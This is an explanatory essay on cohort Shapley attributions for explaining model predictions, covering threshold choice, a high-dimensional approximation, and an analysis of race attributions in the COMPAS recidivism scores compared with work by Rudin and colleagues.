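At about the same time as Mase and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi studied the special case in which two values count as similar only if they are equal. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, they prove that, whatever the model, all features get the same credit if each of the explained record's values is unique in the data. This is common with continuous features, because their values are mostly unique.

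One test of the method used data from 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that relied on only three of ten features. The seven unused features also got credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten credits identical, because no two patients would then share a value.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tried counting patients as similar if their values differed by less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. This made the attributions less sensitive to noise, but the two thresholds gave noticeably different results for some features. They concluded that it was unclear how much smoothing to apply.

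Another of their examples, which does not involve unique values, uses the model 100·x + y and three equally common records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the record (1, 0), y gets a credit of 16.1. For (1, 1), y gets −7.9, even though y is higher there and the model's output increases with y. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y = 0 reveals that the prediction is high.

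A defender of conditional attributions can accept this second example. If y = 0 implies x = 1 in the population, then y = 0 is informative, just as large lots are informative about house prices. The same defence doesn't work for unique values. We can't learn anything about the rents of other flats exactly 903.2 metres from the station if only one flat is at that distance. The distance gets credit because the sample is small, and that credit would fall if we collected more data and narrowed the threshold slowly enough. The two kinds of credit look the same in the output. Zoning's credit for area 205 presumably reflects a real pattern, but its size also depends on how few areas have similar zoning.

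More features make the problem worse. Suppose a tenth of the 506 areas are similar to the explained area on each feature, and the features are independent. Then about 50 other areas remain after one feature, five after two, and usually none after three. Each feature would come fourth or later in 10/13 of the orderings, where it would rarely change the mean. Because the real features are dependent, the number of remaining areas falls more slowly, but the later averages may still use very few areas. Mase and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an average over a few real records is still much better determined than a prediction for an extreme or impossible one.

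### Still a conditional method

Mase and colleagues say that their method "does not escape the catch-22" that Kumar and colleagues described. Cohort Shapley is a conditional method, and it assumes that the features are distributed as they are in the data, made coarser by the similarity rule. If the user sorts every feature into categories and counts records as similar when their categories match, the method gives exactly the conditional Shapley value for the categorized data. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021), by the same team, describes the procedure as concealing the values of some features instead of replacing them.

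Using cohort Shapley still means choosing conditional over interventional attributions, and so giving credit to features that the model ignores. It also means choosing a similarity rule. Mase and colleagues regard the conditional form as an advantage in audits for discrimination. They call choosing a similarity rule a burden, but argue that people can discuss the rule one feature at a time, whereas in other conditional methods the notion of similarity is hidden inside a second model. For example, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* estimates the averages with neural networks trained in advance for use on many different tables. These networks don't require the user to set a threshold, but they can't give an applicant a list of the people she was compared with.

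Users of interventional methods face a comparable choice when they select background data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a random sample of the training records and a clustered summary of them define different value functions, so they give different Shapley values even with unlimited computation. With any background data, though, these methods give zero to a feature the model doesn't use. In cohort Shapley, the only similarity rule that guarantees this is one that treats all the feature's values as similar, which gives the feature zero credit whether or not the model uses it.

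### A version for many features

An exact calculation with d features needs 2^d cohorts. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) avoids this by gradually reducing the weight of dissimilar records instead of removing them one feature at a time.

Each feature has a variable z between 0 and 1. A record's weight is the product of (1 − z) over all the features on which it is dissimilar to the explained record. When every z is 0, all records have weight 1, and the weighted mean is the overall mean. When every z is 1, records that are dissimilar on any feature have weight 0. The method raises every z together from 0 to 1. When they all equal α, a record that is dissimilar on m features has weight (1 − α)^m. At each step, the method calculates how much the weighted mean would change if only one feature's z increased slightly. The sum of these changes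 is that feature's credit.

The work at each step is proportional to the number of records times the number of features. The result is usually close to cohort Shapley but not identical. In the three-feature example without the impossible record, this method gives the unused x3 about 0.0311, while its exact cohort Shapley value is 2/63, or about 0.0317.

Hama and colleagues tested the method on particle collisions recorded at CERN. A neural network predicted invariant mass from 16 features, and two values of a feature counted as similar if they differed by at most a tenth of its range. In the test, they added the features one at a time in order of credit and gave a higher score the earlier the output moved. The output was either the cohort mean or, in a second version, the prediction for an artificial record whose features changed one by one from another collision's values to those of the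 collision being explained.

| Method | Cohort test | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Gradual version | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Weighting records by distance | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| KernelSHAP | not run | 18.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| Cohort sizes only | 1.2 | not run |
| Random order | −0.5 | not run |

(Integrated gradients is an interventional method that uses the model's slopes. The two columns are not on the same scale, because they compare different pairs of records.)

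The gradual version does almost as well as exact cohort Shapley, which is what Hama and colleagues wanted to show. We can't tell from the table which kind of attribution is better, because each kind does best on the test that matches its own definition, as in the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues. The method in the second-last row ranks the features only by how much they shrink the cohort, without using any predictions, and still does slightly better than chance. In the corresponding test that hides features instead of revealing them, it scored 3.1, about a third of cohort Shapley's 9.2. An unusual value is therefore some indication that a feature moves the cohort mean.

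The second test used 2,000 molecules described by 1,024 yes/no features. The model predicted how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. Exact cohort Shapley was impossible, so the researchers compared the gradual version with random sampling of orders. The gradual version took half a second per molecule and scored 0.318, while sampling scored only 0.149 after 75 seconds. For one molecule chosen at random, the features with the largest credits made chemical sense. For example, nitrogen, which makes molecules more soluble in water, lowered the prediction.

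Hama and colleagues prove that the two methods should be close when the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of records, because the explained record then has nearly all the weight at almost every setting of the dials. Sundararajan and Najmi warned about this same situation. If every other molecule differed from the explained one on 5% of the features, fewer than one cohort in a trillion would contain any other molecule. If features were added in random order, the cohort would typically shrink to the explained molecule after about 150 features, and the remaining 870 or so would add nothing. The approximation can therefore be accurate even when the cohorts are too small for us to learn much about the chemistry from them.

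Similarity is also not always clear-cut for yes/no features. To represent the molecules in 1,024 columns, the software had assigned about 44 chemical fragments to each column. Of 22 molecules with a "yes" in one column, only four had the same fragment as the explained molecule. The other 18 counted as similar because they had different fragments assigned to that column.

### Choosing the threshold

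In 2020, Mase and colleagues left the width of the categories as a question for future research, and in 2023 they offered rules of thumb from related statistical problems. One study they cite found that three groups were enough to estimate the slope of a line with little loss of efficiency. Another found little benefit from more than five groups when dividing a population into layers, and a third put the limit at around ten for a mildly curved relationship. These studies were about estimating an average accurately, so they are only loosely relevant to dividing credit for one prediction. The suggested numbers of groups also vary widely. If the features were independent and the groups equal in size, matching on two features would reduce the 506 areas to about 56 with three groups per feature, but to about five with ten.

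*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) instead uses similarity to choose the background record, explaining a home's predicted price by comparing it with one similar, real home. Features on which the two homes match drop out of the explanation, and fewer artificial records are unrealistic because the homes already have much in common. For several features in the paper's housing data, the more similar the two homes were, the more consistently a feature's credit rose with its value. This supports choosing close comparisons, but the method is interventional and still mixes the features of the two homes. The comparison home also can't be identical, since that would leave no difference to explain.

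Cohort Shapley has the same trade-off. A narrow similarity rule compares area 205 with areas that closely resemble it but soon runs out of them, while a wide rule includes plenty of areas but explains less of the price. Users can see which has happened by printing each cohort's size next to its mean. If a feature's cohort contains only the explained area, the feature gets its credit because the area's value for it is rare, and readers of the explanation should be told this.

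## Cohort Shapley and the COMPAS recidivism scores

Cohort Shapley can credit features that a model ignores. This can mislead a homeowner, but it may help someone check whether a model that omits race still disadvantages people of one race. Mase and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones, while among those who were, it had rated White defendants as low risk more often. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias and used a different definition of fairness, under which people with the same rating should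 reoffend equally often, whatever their race.

A score generally can't meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of the people rated high risk reoffend, and 70% of those who reoffend had been rated high risk. If half of the first group reoffends, 47% of its members who don't reoffend were also rated high risk. If 40% of the second group reoffends, that share is 31%.

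### A secret formula

The COMPAS formula is proprietary. According to ProPublica, race is not among its inputs. An interventional method would have to run the formula on artificial defendants, which outsiders can't do. They could train a second model to imitate the scores, but the attributions would then describe that model rather than COMPAS.

Cohort Shapley only averages scores that COMPAS has already produced, so it doesn't need the COMPAS formula. Mase and colleagues compare it with seven other methods and find that it is the only one they could apply to these data. Their comparison isn't exhaustive, because a conditional method that fits a regression to the scores for each set of features would also work without the formula. Cohort Shapley can also explain quantities that have no formula, such as whether a defendant was arrested again or whether the prediction was wrong.

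### Five features and 120 profiles

The researchers first published the analysis in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* and revised it in 2023. They used 5,278 Black and White defendants from ProPublica's data and described each one by five features:

| Feature | Categories |
|---|---|
| Race | Black, White |
| Gender | male, female |
| Age | under 25, 25–45, over 45 |
| Prior offences | 0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, more than 10 |
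| Current charge | felony, not a felony |

The 2021 paper describes the prior offences as convictions and the 2023 paper as arrests. Two defendants counted as similar on a feature if they were in the same category. The prediction was 1 for defendants rated as higher risk and 0 for the others, so a cohort's mean prediction is the share of its members rated as higher risk.

These categories allow 120 profiles, with an average of 44 defendants in each. Everyone with the same profile has the same cohorts and therefore the same attributions. A 26-year-old with one prior offence and a 44-year-old with three get the same attributions if they match on the other features, even if COMPAS rated one high risk and the other low risk. Mase and colleagues present the method as a way to measure fairness for individuals, but in these data it explains the average rating for a profile.

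### What a defendant's race adds

The attribution for race was positive for every Black defendant, with a mean of 0.067, and negative for every White defendant, with a mean of −0.101.

The figure of 0.067 means that learning a Black defendant's race raises the expected share of high ratings by 6.7 percentage points, averaged over the defendants and over the possible orders of learning the five features. Learning race first compares Black defendants with all defendants, while learning it last compares them with everyone who matches them on the other four features.

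We can't tell from the number what COMPAS would have predicted for the same person if he had been White. If the formula doesn't use race, changing only his recorded race would not change the prediction. In their original paper on the method, Mase and colleagues distinguish changing what we know about a person from changing the person's feature values, and they don't treat a large attribution for a protected feature as proof of redlining.

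When similarity means being in the same category, every feature's attributions average exactly zero over the whole dataset, so the smaller group must have the average with the larger magnitude. About 60% of these defendants were Black, so the figure for White defendants is larger (0.101, against 0.067) because they are the smaller group. It does not show that race matters more for them. The difference between the two averages, 0.168, is more informative than either one.

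### Reoffending and errors

Mase and colleagues repeated the calculation for the outcome and the residual. The outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested again within two years, and the residual is the outcome minus the prediction, so it is −1 for a false alarm, 1 for a missed reoffender and 0 for a correct prediction. Because Shapley values are additive, the attributions for the outcome equal those for the prediction plus those for the residual, which gives the middle row below.

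| Quantity explained | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.067 | −0.101 | 0.168 |
| Arrested again | about 0.031 | about −0.047 | about 0.078 |
| Residual | −0.036 | 0.054 | −0.090 |

Race therefore shifts the predictions about twice as much as it shifts the outcomes. Black defendants were arrested again less often than predicted, and White defendants more often. Before any Shapley calculation, the average residuals were −0.035 for Black defendants and 0.054 for White defendants, almost the same as race's attributions. Taking age, prior offences, gender and the charge into account hardly changed the difference between the two groups.

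Turning a risk into a yes-or-no prediction can produce this pattern, which looks like evidence of bias, even when the risk score is accurate. Suppose every person's true risk is either 60% or 40%, and a score measures it exactly. In one group, 60% of people have the higher risk, while in the other only 40% do. If we label everyone with a risk above 50% as a future reoffender, we label 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, but 52% and 48% reoffend. The first group reoffends less than predicted and the second more. This could explain the COMPAS result only if the groups' risks differ even among people with the same age band, priors band, gender and charge, which may well be the case because these categories are so broad.

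Gender had a larger effect than race on the residuals of women. Its mean attribution was −0.082 for women and 0.020 for men, so women were arrested again much less often than predicted. In the histograms of race effects for the prediction, the outcome and false alarms, Black and White defendants were much more clearly separated among men than among women.

The race attributions for false alarms overlapped between Black and White defendants. Race raised the expected false-alarm rate for a few White defendants and lowered it for a few Black defendants. One example is a pair of women, one Black and one White, both under 25 and facing felony charges, with four to six prior offences.

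This first calculation included all the defendants, but someone who is arrested again can't be a false alarm. More Black defendants were arrested again, which left fewer who could be false alarms and so reduced race's attribution. Mase and colleagues then included only people who were not arrested again, which is closer to ProPublica's measure. The attributions for the two races separated clearly, and the disadvantage for Black defendants was stronger.

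### Intervals for sampling error

To estimate uncertainty, the researchers treated the defendants as a sample from a larger population and used the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives each record a random positive weight and recalculates the attributions. An ordinary bootstrap draws records at random and can leave out the person being explained, but the Bayesian bootstrap gives everyone some weight, so no cohort is empty.

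Across 1,000 repetitions, race's mean attribution to the residual was significantly negative for Black defendants and significantly positive for White defendants, both overall and among men and women separately. Mase and colleagues also applied the method to the Black defendant for whom race's attribution to the residual was most negative. The interval was wider, as expected for a single profile, and they acknowledge that it doesn't account for their having picked an extreme case.

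These intervals show how much the results might vary with a different sample of defendants. They don't include uncertainty about the categories or the missing features, because every repetition used the same five columns.

### What race can absorb

Broad categories can increase the credit for race. Suppose a score rates people as high risk if they are under 30 and ignores everything else. All the defendants are between 25 and 45, half of them are Black, and 60% of the Black defendants and 40% of the White ones are under 30. For a Black defendant, race gets these credits:

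| Age categories | If race is learned first | If race is learned last | Credit for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 25–29 and 30–45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

With one wide age band, race gets all the credit for a difference in age. Splitting the band at 30 only halves that credit, because someone who doesn't know a defendant's age can still learn something about it from his race. An auditor might care most about the third column, which compares people who match on everything else, but that column also changes most when the categories change.

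The categories in the COMPAS analysis are wide enough for this to matter. The median Black defendant in Broward County was 27 and the median White defendant was 33, so both medians fall in the 25–45 band. The analysis also puts defendants with one prior offence in the same category as those with three, and Black defendants in these data tended to have longer criminal records. In ProPublica's logistic regression, each prior offence added 0.269 to the log odds of a medium or high rating, and being Black added 0.477. By these estimates, going from one prior offence to three raises the log odds more than being Black does. When other researchers refitted the regression on slightly different data, the figures were 0.155 and 0.521, so it would take more than three additional prior offences to match the increase for being Black.

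Missing features can have a larger effect and even reverse the sign. Suppose half of the defendants are Black, and a score rates these shares as high risk:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 60% | 75% |
| Employed | 10% | 25% |
| All | 45% | 40% |

For the totals, we assume that 70% of Black and 30% of White defendants are unemployed. If race is the only feature, its credit is 0.025 for a Black defendant. If we add employment, the credit for race becomes −0.01 for an unemployed Black defendant and −0.04 for an employed one.

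Employment is a realistic example, because COMPAS uses a questionnaire with questions about work. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* acknowledges that missing variables could change the size or sign of the attributions, and it does not judge whether COMPAS is fair. The 2023 paper adds that the data are probably inadequate for judging the score's merits, partly because ProPublica studied defendants awaiting trial, while the score was also meant for decisions about probation and parole.

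### COMPAS and age

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) had already tried to find out how COMPAS uses age. They describe the general score as combining the defendant's age, age at first arrest and three subscales, which cover criminal involvement, work and education, and substance abuse. The subscales use 26 questionnaire items, but the researchers had data for only the four items on criminal involvement. The current charge is not an input. On this description, age and prior offences are the only two of the five features in the cohort Shapley analysis that correspond to anything the score uses.

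Rudin and colleagues reasoned that, at most ages, somebody in the data must have the lowest possible risk on everything except age. The lower edge of the points in a plot of raw score against age should then show the contribution of age alone. Northpointe's guide gives a formula in which this contribution is linear, but the edge was curved. It fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 points a year up to 50, and 0.021 points a year after that.

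The estimated contribution of age falls by 0.82 points between the ages of 25 and 45, but cohort Shapley, with its three age bands, treats everyone in this range as the same age. ProPublica's regression used the same three bands that Mase and colleagues later adopted. Rudin and colleagues criticized the regression for assuming that the effect of age was linear, even though their own copy of it shows the bands. Its actual weakness is that it ignores age differences within each band, and the cohort Shapley analysis shares this weakness.

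The team then subtracted the estimated contribution of age from each score and used four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race. The typical errors (root mean square) were:

| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

Because race barely improved the predictions, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

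A small improvement in prediction can accompany a noticeable difference between groups. If half of the defendants were Black and the other features revealed nothing about race, the linear model's improvement would correspond to a gap of about 0.21 points between Black and White defendants with the same record. For defendants under 33, that is about the same as the effect of a nearly four-year difference in age. This calculation is rough, and the gap could come from the unmeasured questions about work and drug use, but it suggests that the table is weaker evidence against a racial difference than it appears.

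The conclusion also rests on assumptions that nobody outside the company can check. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remainder, which may mean that the data were poor or that COMPAS relies heavily on the questions the researchers couldn't see. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), a reply to Northpointe, reports that counting arrests instead of charges revealed a somewhat clearer link with criminal history. The researchers also read the company's response as suggesting that COMPAS does transform age non-linearly.

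The two analyses are compatible. The published version of *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) states in its abstract that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race "other than through age and criminal history". Cohort Shapley includes these indirect routes in the credit for race, because race comes before age or prior offences in many orders.

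### Should race get credit if the model doesn't use it?

Mase and colleagues argue that an audit for discrimination must be able to give credit to features the model doesn't use, because another feature can stand in for race, as in redlining. With cohort Shapley, an auditor can add race to the data afterwards and see whether the predictions differ by race, without help from the company that made the model.

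They also give the argument against crediting unused features. Changing an unused feature can't alter the prediction, so advising a rejected loan applicant to change it would be a mistake. Similarly, a credit for race doesn't identify anything in the formula that a defendant's lawyer could challenge. The credit could come from questions about employment, which many people would object to, or from age, which many would accept.

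A rule that uses only age shows how hard these cases are to separate. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for any defendant aged 24 or younger. Its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White ones, because Black defendants tended to be younger. If we applied cohort Shapley to the defendants who were not arrested again, with race and age as the only features, the average credit for race would differ by about 5 percentage points between the groups. The age band under 25 matches the rule exactly, so this difference wouldn't come from badly chosen categories. Whether it reveals discrimination depends on whether courts should use age at all, which Rudin and colleagues leave open.

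Adding more features doesn't resolve the question either. As in the two audits that Kumar and colleagues imagine, a postcode that is a proxy for race would receive some of race's attribution. An auditor who wants to know whether race matters among otherwise similar defendants should look at the step where race is learned last, and report it separately from the average over all orders.

### A check that nobody seems to have made

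No later audit with cohort Shapley appears to have been published, and nobody seems to have repeated the COMPAS analysis with different age or priors categories. In the closest work, Hama and colleagues extended the method to data with many features but didn't use it to study fairness, while Hwang and colleagues varied age bands and racial categories in census data but used SHAP.

The check would be simple because ProPublica's data and the code for cohort Shapley are both public, and five features require only 32 cohorts per profile. Someone could split the 25–45 band into five-year bands, count prior offences individually up to ten, and see how far the difference of 0.168 falls. But finer categories would leave fewer people in each cohort. Ten age bands instead of three would give 400 profiles with an average of 13 defendants each, and some profiles would contain only one or two people.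 The Bayesian bootstrap may not reveal this problem, because changing the weight of the only person in a cohort doesn't change its mean, so an auditor would have to check the cohort sizes directly.
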